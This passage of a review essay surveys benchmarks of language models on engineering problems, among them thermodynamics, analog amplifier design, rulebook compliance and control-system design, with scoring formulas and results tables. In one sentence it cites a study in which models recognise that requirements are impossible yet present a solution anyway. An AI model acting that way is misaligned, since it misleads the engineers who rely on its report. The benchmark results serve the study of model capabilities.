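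A high rubric score doesn't guarantee a workable design either. Some of the same researchers tested this in *EngiAgent* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026), which collected 53 open-ended problems and used numerical checks and expert review to determine whether each solution respected the data, the physical laws and the safety limits. Prompted directly, GPT-4o produced a feasible solution to 3 of the 53 problems, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 produced none. Yet the three models' written answers averaged about 5 out of 10 on a rubric covering the same four abilities as Level 3.

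MM-Agent, an existing system for mathematical modeling, averaged 8.1 out of 10 when running on DeepSeek-V3, but again only 3 of its 53 answers were feasible. Many read well but gave no numerical results, and others violated a limit such as a device's capacity. With EngiAgent's own system, which checks the model and its results and sends errors back for correction, 40 of DeepSeek-V3's 53 answers were feasible. EngiBench's Level 3 scores measure the quality of a written proposal, so they probably overstate how often such proposals would work.

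### EngTrace: the same problem with fifteen sets of numbers

Fixed rewrites, like any published questions, can leak into training data. *ENGTRACE* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2025) instead uses 150 templates, 30 each for chemical, electrical, civil, industrial and mechanical engineering. Each template is a short program that chooses realistic values, calculates the answer and writes out the problem. Anyone can use the templates to generate new problems.

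In some templates, a new value can move the problem into a different physical regime, where another equation applies. Water in a pipe, for example, flows smoothly at low speed and becomes turbulent at high speed, which changes the formula for friction. A model that has memorized the steps for one regime will fail in the other, though it could still pass with new numbers in the same regime.

An error in a template would affect every problem made from it, so three experts reviewed each template and solved an example by hand. In the first round, a majority rejected 15 of the 147 templates that had passed a check by language models. After six rounds, the experts had unanimously approved all 150 templates.

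Since the program calculates every intermediate value, it can also check a model's working. Gull and colleagues call these values milestones. In the rewritten cable question, they would include the 0.368 ohm/km inside the bracket and the final 5.0 V. Milestone coverage is the share of these values that a response states. A program searches the response for them, and a language model judges the 11% to 24% that the program can't find. A further check recalculates the arithmetic shown in the response.

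The current results cover eleven models, some of them released in the second half of 2026. Each model answered 15 versions of every template, 2,250 problems in all, without tools. Here are seven of them:

| Model | Correct final answers | Templates solved in all 15 versions | Milestone coverage | Correct answers with a suspected arithmetic slip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 98.8% | 90.0% | 89.9% | 0.6% |
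| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98.7% | 86.7% | 92.2% | 14.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 98.0% | 83.3% | 91.2% | 0.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 96.9% | 72.0% | 89.2% | 7.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 91.7% | 69.3% | 88.1% | 6.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 89.9% | 51.3% | 89.2% | 23.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 80.8% | 31.3% | 81.2% | 14.7% |

The test is nearly saturated if only final answers are scored. The five best models scored between 94% and 98% even on the advanced templates, and a larger model, GPT-5.4, reached 99.7% on a subset of 450 problems. The weaknesses EngiBench found in early-2025 models have therefore largely disappeared from the leading models, at least on textbook problems.

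Testing 15 versions of each template shows differences between models that testing one version would not. GPT-5.4 mini was 2 points behind DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in final answers, but it solved every version of 72% of the templates, while DeepSeek did so for 90%. No model failed every version of more than five templates. The weaker models can usually do the calculation but don't do it correctly every time, which matters to an engineer who runs the same calculation for every cable in a building.

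The written working also helps show why an answer is wrong. Wrong answers from the four lowest-scoring models still contained about half of the milestones, and up to a quarter of these answers contained all of them. Three experts read 137 wrong answers from four models and attributed most to calculation slips. Conceptual errors, such as using a wrong formula, were more common on the harder problems than on the easy ones. A multiple-choice score would not distinguish these two kinds of error, because a model could still pick the right option after making either.

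Correct responses can still show a calculation whose result doesn't follow from its own numbers, as about one in seven from Claude Sonnet 5 did. These rates don't rank the models by how careful they are, because a response that shows more arithmetic gives the program more to check. The program could read about ten calculations per response from Qwen3, and about three to six from most of the others. Together with a language model that looked for flawed steps, the program's checks found only 36% of the flawed steps that experts had marked in correct answers. A response that states a rule wrongly but still gets the right number passes the automatic checks.

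Longer problems remain harder, with each additional milestone raising the odds of a wrong answer by about a fifth on average across the models. *Classroom Final Exam* (2026), a test drawn from university courses, likewise found that strong models can often do each step correctly on its own but fail to carry the intermediate results through a long derivation.

Gull and colleagues also repeated EngiBench's experiment of adding knowledge, by putting the governing equations in the prompt. The score of gpt-oss-20b rose by 6.8 points, partly because it less often ran out of space before answering. The scores of Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 mini changed by less than 5 points. Rewording the problems did not significantly change any model's score. Missing formulas and unfamiliar wording therefore explain few of current models' failures on problems like these. The rewording kept the numbers and the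 structure, so this result doesn't rule out that the models had been trained on very similar problems.

### ThermoQA: values that a model can't round to the nearest option

Some engineering knowledge consists of measured properties rather than formulas. For example, a power plant engineer needs to know the enthalpy of steam at a particular temperature and pressure. Enthalpy is a measure of the energy the steam carries, and engineers traditionally look it up in a table. *THERMOQA* (Düzkar, 2026) contains 293 free-form questions that depend on such values. A program calculates the answers, using the CoolProp software for water and refrigerant and standard equations for air.

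The first tier has 110 questions that ask for properties directly. The second has 101 questions about single machines such as turbines, and the third has 82 about complete cycles, such as a power plant or a refrigerator. In the second and third tiers, a model earns credit for each correct step:

score = (sum of the weights of the correct steps) / (sum of all the weights)

In a power plant question, for example, the enthalpy at one point counts once and the plant's final efficiency counts five times. Six models answered everything three times without tools, and these are their average scores:

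| Model | Properties | Single machines | Whole cycles | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 96.4% | 92.1% | 93.6% | 94.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 97.8% | 90.8% | 89.7% | 93.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.9% | 90.8% | 87.5% | 92.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90.5% | 89.2% | 81.0% | 87.4% |
| Grok 4 | 91.8% | 87.9% | 80.4% | 87.3% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 85.2% | 76.2% | 52.7% | 73.0% |

Gemini was best at properties and third on whole cycles, where Claude led by 6 points. The Chinese model MiniMax M2.5 scored 32.5 points lower on the last tier than on the first. Recall of properties is therefore only a partial guide to analysis, much as in EngiBench. Düzkar discloses using Claude to help develop the benchmark, although the scoring program treats all models alike.

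The first tier also shows where memorized tables stop working. Above 374 °C and about 22 megapascals, water is supercritical, neither liquid nor vapor, and near that point its properties change sharply with temperature and pressure. On the ten supercritical questions, GPT-5.4 scored 89.5% and MiniMax 45%. Asked for the enthalpy at 402 °C and 25.3 megapascals, one model interpolated between memorized entries and got 1,887 kJ/kg, when the true figure is 2,586. If the question had been multiple choice, with options of 2,586, 2,890, 3,100 and 3,300, the option nearest the model's answer would have been the correct one, and the model could have earned full marks by choosing it despite its 27% error.

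Another common error was that models multiplied the ideal work by the efficiency for compressors as well as turbines. Multiplying is correct for a turbine, which delivers less work than an ideal one, but a real compressor needs more work than an ideal one, so the ideal work should be divided by the efficiency. For a compressor with ideal work of 40 kJ/kg and an efficiency of 82%, multiplying gives 32.8 kJ/kg instead of 48.8, and a designer who relied on the lower figure would choose a motor that is too small. A multiple-choice question would reveal this mistake only if the test maker had anticipated it and listed 32.8 as a distractor, but a free-form answer reveals it either way.

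Questions about R-134a, a common refrigerant, were the hardest in the second tier. The models scored 44% to 63% on them, compared with 75% to 98% on water. Düzkar attributes this to training data, in which steam tables are far more common than refrigerant tables. Differing conventions may also have lowered the scores. Enthalpy has no natural zero, so different tables start from different points, and models often used another table's starting point even though the question specified one. Only ten questions covered R-134a, and most of them were about compressors, so it is hard to tell whether the refrigerant or the compressors made them difficult.

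Düzkar describes the tolerance as 2%, the usual standard for homework, but under the full rule an answer also passes if it is within 0.5 of the true value, or within 0.02 for ratios such as efficiency. This makes no difference for an enthalpy in the thousands. But the specific volume in the supercritical question is 0.006 m³/kg, so any answer from 0 to 0.5 would pass under the rule as written. The property scores are therefore probably somewhat too high.

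When Düzkar let the models call CoolProp in a preliminary trial, property scores rose to nearly 100% but cycle scores hardly changed. The trial makes the same comparison as adding knowledge to a problem, and its results suggest that errors in whole cycles come mainly from the analysis. However, Düzkar doesn't give the figures and also found that one wrong property often spoils later steps, so a full trial with tools might show a larger gain.

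### Problems with one right answer

Apart from EngiBench's Level 3, every problem in these three sets is fully specified and has one right answer. The method requires this, because a program can calculate the correct result of a rewritten problem only if the problem supplies everything the calculation needs. Gull and colleagues describe their problems as examination-style for this reason, and Düzkar notes that real engineering also involves trade-offs, incomplete specifications and judgment.

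A thousand versions of the pump house cable question could establish whether a model calculates voltage drop reliably, but none would test whether it notices that no cable of the required thickness fits the duct. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it* (2026) concerns a further failure, in which a model recognizes that the requirements can't be met but presents a solution anyway.

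## A case in one field: analog circuits, from textbook questions to amplifier design

Analog circuits make a good case study because researchers have tested language models on them at each stage, from questions with one right answer to design. An analog circuit handles signals that vary continuously, such as the voltage from a microphone, whereas a digital circuit works with ones and zeros. One of the most common analog building blocks is the operational amplifier, or op amp, which multiplies the difference between two voltages.

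### What an amplifier designer has to balance

In *Dataset Construction for Training LLM to Learn Analog Circuit Knowledge*, Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) at Fudan University in Shanghai set a typical design task, which is to design an op amp with a gain above 85 decibels, a gain-bandwidth product above 5 MHz, a phase margin above 55° and power consumption below 250 microwatts.

A gain of 85 decibels means the output is about 17,800 times as large as the input difference. Gain falls as frequency rises, and the gain-bandwidth product describes how fast. With a product of 5 MHz, an engineer can have a gain of 10 up to about 500 kHz or a gain of 100 up to about 50 kHz.

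Phase margin is a measure of stability. Engineers nearly always feed part of an op amp's output back to its input to correct errors. The output lags behind the input, and if the lag reaches 180° while the gain is still above 1, the correction reinforces the error and the amplifier oscillates. The phase margin is the number of degrees left before that happens. For a simple two-stage amplifier it is roughly

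PM ≈ 90° − arctan(f_u / f_2)

where f_u is the frequency at which the gain has fallen to 1 and f_2 is the frequency at which the second stage starts to lag. With f_u at 5 MHz and f_2 at 7.2 MHz, the margin is 55°. If the designer doubles f_u to 10 MHz to get a faster amplifier, the margin drops to 36°. Doubling f_2 as well restores it, but this takes at least twice the current in the second stage, which uses more power. Noise adds a further constraint. Making the input transistors respond more strongly to the signal reduces the noise, but it also raises f_u and so reduces the phase margin.

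An op amp is also only one of many analog blocks. In *Analog Design Experiments With AI*, Razavi (2026), who wrote one of the field's standard textbooks, counts about a dozen basic blocks in digital design and about 50 in analog. Most of the analog blocks come in several topologies (arrangements of connected components), so a designer has hundreds to choose from. Razavi ranks a designer's skills in five levels: analyzing a circuit correctly, predicting how a change will affect it, designing a given topology to meet specifications, choosing among topologies, and inventing new ones.

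Much of the knowledge for the lower levels is in textbooks. Language models learn from the code and advice that programmers share on sites such as GitHub and Stack Overflow. Chen and colleagues point out that analog design has far less public text of this kind, so they used books as training material.

### AMSBench: questions from books and datasheets

The main public test in the field is *AMSbench* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which covers analog circuits and circuits that mix analog and digital parts. Its roughly 8,000 questions come from research papers, textbooks and the datasheets of commercial chips. About 6,000 test whether a model can read a circuit diagram, and about 2,000 test circuit analysis. There are also 68 design tasks, with 28 circuits to design and 40 measurements to set up.

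The text-only part, AMSBench-TQA, contains multiple-choice questions. An earlier draft of *AMSbench* lists 532 questions at undergraduate level, 625 at graduate level and 100 at engineer level, 1,257 in all. The engineer-level questions concern trade-offs between a circuit's performance figures.

Seven of the eight models, all from 2025 or before, got 84% to 90% of the undergraduate and graduate questions right. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 did best on the engineer-level questions, with 58%, and the weakest model got 16%. Shi and colleagues conclude that models don't clearly understand how circuits are expected to perform in practice.

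That conclusion depends on what the engineer-level questions test, and one published example is doubtful. It gives a voltage regulator's reference voltage, load regulation and dropout voltage, and asks how these affect its output voltage, current limit and ripple rejection. Those values don't determine a regulator's current limit. A model could answer by recognizing a particular chip's datasheet, but an engineer who understood regulators and had never seen that datasheet might be unable to answer.

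These are the results of three of the models on tasks from each part of AMSBench:

| Task | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a circuit's function from its diagram | 95% | 93% | 88% |
| Undergraduate questions, text only | 89% | 88% | 90% |
| Count the components in a diagram | 65% | 51% | 36% |
| Engineer-level questions, text only | 39% | 58% | 45% |
| Design a circuit that passes simulation | 54% | 49% | 64% |
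| Set up a correct measurement of a circuit | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The design row gives the share of five attempts at each circuit that passed, averaged over the 28 circuits. With so few circuits, the differences between the models could be luck. Results also varied widely between circuits, which the averages don't show. All three models succeeded every time on a basic inverter and a simple current source, but none produced a working voltage regulator, comparator or analog-to-digital converter. GPT-4o's attempt at the converter stopped after the input stage. Two weaker models have published averages above 40% even though the detailed results show zero on every circuit, so the results for individual circuits are the safer guide.

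The zeros in the last row matter for design too. To learn whether an amplifier has a phase margin of 55°, an engineer has to connect the right signal sources and run the right simulation. None of the models could do this, so they couldn't have checked their own designs without help.

Reading a diagram was a weakness that multiple-choice scores partly hid. Shi and colleagues had models write out a netlist, which is a text list of every component and its connections. They scored it by

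NED = (|T ∪ P| − |T ∩ P|) / |T|

where T is the set of true connections and P is the set the model listed. A perfect netlist scores 0. If a circuit has 10 connections and the model lists 10, of which 6 are right, the score is (14 − 6)/10, or 0.8. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with an average of 0.91, which means almost as many errors as there were connections. Yet it named the function of 95% of circuits correctly when it could choose from a list.

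### Recognizing a circuit and analyzing it

A model can name a circuit from its general shape, but analyzing it requires knowing what each component does. CIRCUIT, a test from MIT, has 510 analog-circuit questions with numerical answers. Like EngTrace, it repeats problems with different numbers, and its stricter score gives credit for a problem only if the model solves several versions.

Skelic (2024) reports that GPT-4o did best, but that its stricter score fell as the required number of versions rose, so the ordinary score overstated how many kinds of circuit it understood. Human reviewers found that GPT-4o generally chose suitable formulas and rarely made arithmetic errors. Most of its mistakes came from misreading which components were connected.

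Two other tests cover a wider range of work. MMCircuitEval has 3,614 questions on digital and analog circuits from different stages of chip design. CircuitSense covers perception, analysis and design, and includes problems that require the model to derive a formula from a diagram. Chen and colleagues cite CircuitSense as evidence of a critical gap between models' ability to read a diagram and their ability to reason about it in symbols.

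Razavi's own questions show how recognition can mislead a model. He gave Gemini 3.1 Pro 44 of 80 points on 20 questions about how changes to a circuit would affect it. The model did well on familiar material, and the analysis in one correct answer closely resembled two of his books. He then showed it a frequency divider with an extra inverter. Gemini identified the inverter as a keeper, a part that helps a circuit hold a stored value, but the inverter creates a shortcut that speeds the circuit up. When Razavi pointed out that the connections didn't fit a keeper, Gemini replied that the drawing must contain a mistake.

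*Razavi-Bench* (Zhang, Toomey and Jang, 2026) turned these questions and 30 earlier ones into a benchmark and tested 73 models on it. A language model graded the written answers against a rubric. The benchmark includes look-alikes, textbook circuits with one transistor replaced by another type. For the ordinary inverter, 95% of answers earned full credit. When the upper transistor was changed so that the circuit no longer worked as an inverter, only 24% did. Answers that identified a look-alike as the original textbook circuit always scored zero.

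The models' written reasoning suggests why. Most started by naming a familiar circuit, often before stating any transistor type. Claude Opus 4.8 noted that the arrows in one diagram didn't settle a transistor's type, but still gave the textbook name. Claude Fable 5.2 checked the arrow, saw that the transistor was the other type and answered correctly. AMSBench's questions about a circuit's function can't distinguish recognizing a circuit from checking its transistors if all the circuits are familiar.

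The newest models have largely overcome this weakness. The top score on Razavi-Bench rose from 29% to 98% in 30 months, and nearly 90% of the rise came before the full reference answers were published. Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Opus 5.5 lead. Gemini's few remaining errors mostly involve trade-offs. For example, widening two transistors in a comparator speeds it up only until their added capacitance slows it down. Leading models can therefore analyze short, self-contained circuit problems, including unfamiliar ones, though 50 questions are a small sample of the field.

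### Training a model on twenty textbooks

Chen and colleagues tested whether a smaller model could learn the subject from books. They collected 20 textbooks, from basic circuit theory to books on particular circuits, and split them into about 2,690 subsections. DeepSeek-R1 wrote questions from each subsection and answered them with its full reasoning. A final step removed malformed items and replaced phrases such as "according to Eq. (3)" with the equation itself.

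One question is about a resistor, an inductor and a capacitor connected in parallel. The voltage oscillates within an envelope that shrinks as e^(−t/(2RC)), and the solver must find when the envelope falls to 37% of its starting value. Since 37% is about 1/e, the answer is t = 2RC. The wrong options are RC, 1/(RC) and 2/ω₀, where ω₀ is the circuit's natural frequency. A solver who forgets the factor of 2 would choose RC, but 1/(RC) has units of inverse time and can be ruled out by checking units.

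The result was 15,310 worked questions containing 112.65 million tokens, the word fragments that models process. The books contain only 7.26 million tokens, so most of the training text is DeepSeek-R1's reasoning about the books. The researchers checked 500 of the questions by hand and found factual errors in 43 and formatting faults in two.

They then trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model with 32 billion parameters, on this material and 20,000 general examples from mathematics, programming and science. Training on a narrow subject can make a model forget other skills, so they minimized a combined loss:

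L = L_CE + 0.1 · D_KL

L_CE is large when the model predicts the training answers poorly, and D_KL is large when its word probabilities have moved far from those of the original model. Including the D_KL term raised the score by about 2.5 points on average over three training runs.

On AMSBench-TQA, the model's score rose from 68.92% to 84.59%, the best of three runs. The two repeat runs reached 84.17% and 82.98%. DeepSeek-R1, which generated the training questions and is about 20 times as large, scored 84.93%. Nearly matching a much larger model on a textbook test is a useful result for a company that wants to run its own model.

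Only part of the headline gain comes from analog knowledge. Training on the general examples alone, which contain no analog material, raised the score to 79.93%. Adding the textbook questions raised it another 4.7 points. The textbook questions alone gave 82.81%, which Chen and colleagues take as evidence that these questions matter more than the general examples. But the questions come with long worked reasoning, so they could have improved the model's reasoning as well as its knowledge of circuits. Training on the plain text of the books added only 2 points, although that text was much shorter.

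How a test is run can also greatly change the score. Chen and colleagues measured GPT-4o at 73.24%, while Shi and colleagues' results for the same model come to about 86% if every question counts equally. That difference is too large to come from removing a few questions, so it probably comes from the prompt, the grading or the version of GPT-4o. The comparison between the trained and untrained models is more reliable, because Chen and colleagues tested both the same way.

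The training books may also overlap with the test. AMSBench drew on well-known textbooks, including Razavi's, and the 20 training books probably include some of the same ones or explain the same circuits similarly. Chen and colleagues searched for training questions that resembled test questions, checked the closest pairs by hand and removed 76 test questions, which left 1,181. This should catch most near copies, but like other leak filters it may miss reworded questions. To find out whether the model can apply the knowledge more widely, the researchers would need to test it on questions from books left out of training.

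Some questions without overlap are also poor evidence of knowledge. One is about the advantages of a fully differential sample-and-hold circuit at high speed. The answer marked correct is "higher precision and performance", and the distractors include reduced distortion and faster processing. A version of the model trained without the D_KL term classed three of the four options as valid, an assessment an engineer could defend, and then chose the wrong one.

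### From questions to an amplifier

Chen and colleagues then gave the op amp task to four versions of the model, with ten attempts each. The model worked inside Atelier, a framework that fixes the order of the design steps, provides a knowledge base of circuit designs, returns simulation results and uses an optimization program to find the component values. The model chooses a topology, suggests changes to it, writes the netlist, and lists the values to tune and their ranges. It can go through this cycle up to four times.

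In one attempt, the trained model chose a known topology whose phase margin was only 36°. It then made a real design decision of the kind textbooks explain, adding a resistor to improve stability, and the second design met every specification.

The overall results show no such clear benefit:

| Training | AMSBench-TQA | Designs that met the specifications | Average figure of merit |
|---|---|---|---|
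| None | 68.92% | 7 of 10 | 374 |
| General examples only | 79.93% | 7 of 10 | 452 |
| Textbook questions only | 82.81% | 6 of 10 | 378 |
| Both | 84.59% | 7 of 10 | 533 |

The fully trained model gained almost 16 points on the questions but succeeded at no more designs than the untrained one. The model trained only on textbook questions succeeded at one fewer. Its failures were usually errors in netlist syntax or output format, which suggests that learning more about circuits had reduced its ability to follow instructions.

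The last column, figure of merit, is more favorable. A figure of merit combines several measures of performance, and for amplifiers it typically increases with speed and decreases with power use. The fully trained model's average was 42% higher than the untrained one's, so the training may have improved the quality of the designs. But the question score doesn't predict the figure of merit well either. The model trained only on textbook questions scored 3 points higher on the test than the one trained on general examples, yet had a clearly lower figure of merit.

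Some of the 42% may also come from a single design. The published averages seem to count failed attempts as zero, since the average gain and phase margin are below the required minimums even though most attempts passed. If so, the untrained model's successful designs averaged about 535. The successful design described above scored 1,107. If it was one of the ten attempts, replacing its score with 535 would remove more than a third of the difference between the two models.

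Ten attempts are also too few to show that the training had no effect on success. A result of 7 out of 10 is compatible with a true success rate from about 40% to 89%. The study shows that a question score can rise a lot without a visible rise in design success, but it can't establish how much textbook knowledge helps.

### What a fair test would need

A better experiment would give the same design tasks, in the same framework, to several models with clearly different question scores. It would need many more attempts. Reliably detecting a rise in the success rate from 70% to 85%, for example, would take about 120 attempts per model. It would also need a variety of circuits, since a model might know one amplifier well.

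*Long-Horizon Analog Design Bench* (2026) provides the design half of such an experiment. Seventeen chip designers contributed 50 tasks, ranging from a five-transistor amplifier to complete analog-to-digital converters. The models worked as agents, editing files and running simulations on their own, with two hours for each attempt. A separate program tested the finished circuit, and the design passed only if it met every requirement. The researchers tested 15 models, with 150 attempts each.

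Success rates ranged from 8% for GLM-5.2 and MiMo 2.5 Pro to 78% for Claude Fable 5. Of the failed attempts, 98% had no recorded violation of the rules for a valid circuit but didn't meet the electrical requirements. One run from a longer trial shows how the trade-offs cause this. After about three hours, GPT-5.6 Sol had an amplifier that met all the requirements, but it couldn't see the test results, so it kept editing. Its final version failed because the noise was 318 microvolts, above the limit of 300.

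The researchers also varied the knowledge they gave the agents. Written advice on designing and debugging circuits changed DeepSeek V4 Pro's six-hour success rate on the full set by between −6 and +3 points. Giving it a suitable topology for each task, without component values, raised the rate from 59% to 78%. The same topologies raised GPT-5.6 Sol's rate by less than 1 point, although it found working designs sooner. DeepSeek, the weaker model, seems to have been limited by difficulty finding a suitable topology rather than by a lack of general design advice.

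This could also explain why the Fudan models performed so similarly. Atelier's knowledge base helps the model with topologies, and its optimizer finds the component values, so a model that knows less can still produce a working amplifier. A fair test should therefore run each model with and without such help. Results also depend on the harness, the software that runs the agent. GPT-5.6 Sol's two-hour success rate varied from 56% to 72% across five harnesses. The main experiment used one harness for most models and another for OpenAI's.

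The comparison lacks a question score for each of the 15 models. Coding scores are only a partial substitute, since six models with nearly the same score on a programming benchmark had success rates from 31% to 78% on the circuits. Running AMSBench-TQA on all 15 would cost little compared with the design attempts, which cost more than $4,700 for Claude Fable 5 alone. The undergraduate and graduate questions would probably not separate the best models, because much older ones already scored close to 90%. Razavi-Bench's look-alikes and trade-off questions would work better for models in the middle of the range, which still differ in whether they analyze a circuit or only recognize it.

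## Design tasks checked by simulation and by rules

Several cables would suit the pump house, so an engineer's choice cannot be graded against a single correct answer. The amplifier tests suggest an alternative. The model submits something a computer can run, such as a list of component values, a program or a model file. A simulator calculates how the design would behave, and a grading program compares the result with the requirements. For the pump house, the model could submit a cable size and route. The program would calculate the voltage drop while the pump starts and runs, the conductor temperature and the space left in the duct, and would accept any cable within all the limits.

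The model has no options to pick from, and an unexpected design can earn full marks if it works. A working design is stronger evidence than a rubric score for a written proposal, the kind used in EngiBench's Level 3. But the people who write the grading program must still decide in advance what to measure, under which conditions, and what counts as good enough.

### Checking a design against a rulebook

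One step short of designing something is checking whether a finished design obeys the rules. Doris, Grandi and colleagues (2024), in *DesignQA*, built 1,451 questions around the 140-page rulebook of Formula SAE, a competition in which student teams design, build and race a car. MIT's team supplied drawings and test data from its own car. These are the results for GPT-4o, the best of the 2024 models they tested, with the whole rulebook in its prompt:

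| Task | Questions | GPT-4o | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quote a given rule | 1,192 | 0.885 | 0.082 |
| List every rule on a subject | 30 | 0.424 | 0.137 |
| Name a highlighted part | 31 | 0.540 | 0.358 |
| Say whether a part is visible | 62 | 72.6% | 50% |
| Check a drawing against a size rule | 120 | 82.5% | 50% |
| Check performance data against a rule | 16 | 93.8% | 50% |

The first three rows give F1 scores. F1 combines precision P, the share of the model's answer that is right, with recall R, the share of the right answer that the model gave:

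F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If ten rules deal with a subject and a model lists eight, of which four are correct, its precision is 0.5, its recall is 0.4 and its F1 score is 0.44, slightly better than GPT-4o's average. When Doris and colleagues asked GPT-4o for all the rules on aerodynamics, it left out several that contain the word "aerodynamic".

The 82.5% for size rules is less impressive than it looks, because two-thirds of the drawings obey the rule and a model that always answered "yes" would get 67%. GPT-4o sometimes read one dimension where it should have added or subtracted two. Its only mistake on the performance questions was similar. It checked the driver heights that the car could accommodate but did not check the weights, which broke the rule.

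Putting the whole rulebook in the prompt cost at least ten times as much as having a simple search program pick out relevant passages, but the program often picked the wrong ones. GPT-4o's score for quoting rules fell to 0.186 when it relied on this program. *MCERF* (2026) describes a retrieval system meant to fix this. But better search may not be enough for a weak model. When Doris and colleagues made sure that the small open model LLaVA-1.5 received relevant passages, it quoted rules far better but improved only slightly on most other tasks.

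The compliance questions specify which rule to check. At work, an engineer first has to find every rule that applies. That is closer to the listing task, where GPT-4o had its lowest score. The questions also don't test whether a car is fast, and a car can comply with all 140 pages of rules and still be slow.

### A control task from prompt to simulation

*Toward Engineering AGI* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces EngDesign, a set of 101 design tasks in nine fields with 473 separately graded items. More than 40 contributors proposed 186 tasks, and reviewers rejected 85 of them. Each remaining task comes with a reference design that meets every requirement, so a solution exists. The grading programs use the tools of each field, such as MATLAB for control systems, and return a pass or fail, a score out of 100 and a log of the simulation.

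One task concerns a machine that resonates, or vibrates strongly, at about 13 radians per second. The prompt describes it by the formula

G(s) = (0.5/s) · 169 / (s² + 0.26s + 169)

Replacing s with jω, where j is the square root of −1, gives the machine's response at a frequency of ω radians per second. The controller should make the machine follow commands up to 3 radians per second. The prompt supplies a recipe for an initial controller:

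C(s) = K · (√10·s + 3) / (√11·s), where K = 1/|G(3j)|

At 3 radians per second the size of G is 0.176, so K is 5.68 and the controller is (17.96s + 17.04)/(3.317s). OpenAI's o4-mini reached this result, then divided top and bottom by 3.317 and submitted (5.414s + 5.137)/s. Dividing both parts of a fraction by the same number leaves its value unchanged, but Guo and colleagues count this step as an error because, they write, it changes the controller's gain. A program that compared coefficients with a reference could wrongly reject the answer, while a simulation would give the same result for both forms.

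Simulation also exposes a problem with the recipe itself. At 13 radians per second, the resonance raises the gain around the loop to about 10, and the lag there is about 184°. As with the op amp, this makes the loop unstable, so the machine would shake harder and harder. One remedy is to multiply the controller by a notch filter, which weakens the signal around the resonance:

N(s) = (s² + 0.26s + 169) / (s + 13)²

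The loop is now stable, with a phase margin of about 47°, but its gain falls to 1 at 2.7 radians per second, slightly short of the required 3. Raising the controller's gain by 11% corrects this and leaves a phase margin of 46°.

Guo and colleagues give an example rubric that awards 20 of 100 points for a stable controller that meets only some of the performance requirements. Under such a rubric, the initial controller would earn nothing for stability, and the first version with the filter would earn partial credit. The adjusted version could pass, as could many other controllers, including ones without a notch filter.

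### Pass rates and repeated attempts

Each model had three separate attempts at each task, without access to the simulator. The table gives the share of attempts that met every requirement, for four of the models:

| Field | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robotics | 63.3% | 56.7% | 33.3% | 26.7% |
| Signal processing | 41.2% | 12.8% | 21.6% | 17.6% |
| Computer architecture | 40.0% | 0% | 40.0% | 20.0% |
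| Structures | 38.5% | 50.0% | 30.8% | 25.6% |
| Control | 35.2% | 33.3% | 16.7% | 18.5% |
| Operating systems | 25.0% | 9.5% | 0% | 4.2% |
| Mechanical systems | 23.8% | 0% | 14.3% | 0% |
| Digital hardware | 20.5% | 43.6% | 33.3% | 10.3% |
| Analog circuits | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| All tasks | 34.4% | 29.5% | 22.6% | 15.7% |

OpenAI's o3 had the best overall rate. Guo and colleagues report two rates for o3 on structures, 30.8% and 38.5%, and only the higher one is consistent with its overall rate. Most fields have few tasks, with five each in computer architecture and analog circuits, so comparisons between fields are rough. Gemini scored zero in computer architecture and earned no partial credit there, which may mean that its answers didn't fit the required format.

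These models date from 2024 and 2025. The zero scores on analog circuits are out of date, since Claude Fable 5, which could run simulations itself, later succeeded in most of its analog design attempts.

A single attempt is an unreliable guide to what a model can do. Of the tasks that o3 solved at least once in three attempts, it solved 61% all three times. This implies it solved roughly 40% to 46% of all tasks at least once, compared with an average of 34% per attempt.

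In another experiment, Guo and colleagues let four models revise their designs on 71 of the tasks. After each round, the model received its previous design, the score, the measured performance and the grading log. After ten rounds, o3 passed almost 60% of the tasks. Part of this gain probably comes from having more attempts. The feedback was also unusually good, because it came from the grading program. Engineers can simulate and revise a design, but they don't usually get scores from the final evaluation while they are still working on it.

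Guo and colleagues sorted the failures of three models by cause, allowing several causes per task. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, gaps in engineering knowledge and violations of stated constraints each made up 32% of the causes. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the shares were 31% and 36%, respectively. Misapplied textbook patterns and invented facts came next. Calculation errors, the main problem in EngTrace, made up at most 9% for any model. The exact shares may be somewhat unreliable, given the dispute over the controller's gain.

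o4-mini failed more clearly on a robotics task that asked for the length of a path for a vehicle with a minimum turning radius of 8. The vehicle starts facing west and must arrive facing north at a point southwest of the start. o4-mini gave the straight-line distance, 49.96, without planning a path, and estimated its error at about 0.05. The vehicle could not follow that line and still arrive facing north.

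More reasoning didn't reliably help either. Telling GPT-4o to work step by step raised its pass rate on the openly available tasks from 12.7% to 14.3%, or one more task out of 63. On one operating-system task, its score dropped from 80 to 0 because it analyzed the problem at length and never wrote the program.

### Improving a design that already works

Engineers often start from a working design and try to make it lighter, faster or cheaper. *Frontier-Eng* (Chi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) collects 47 tasks of this kind, from battery charging to steel towers. The model receives a valid starting design and proposes changes. A simulator or another checking program rejects any version that breaks a hard constraint, such as a limit on stress or temperature, and scores the rest. The model can't edit the grading program, and its final result is the best valid score it reaches within a fixed number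 of steps.

Nine models had 100 steps per task in the main experiment. GLM-5, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, improved on the starting design in 46 of the 47 tasks, or 97.9%. That sounds like near mastery, but any improvement counts, and the starting designs can be crude. The starting policy for a data center, for example, postpones no work and leaves the battery alone. GLM-5 beat the starting design in all four of these tasks:

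| Task | Starting design | GLM-5 | Best of the nine models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption speed (higher is better) | 7.5 | 8.0 | 39.8 (GPT-5.4) |
| Factory schedules (100 is the known optimum) | 80.5 | 88.5 | 96.1 (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| Weight of a truss (lower is better) | 5,402 | 1,139 | 968 (Claude Opus 4.6) |
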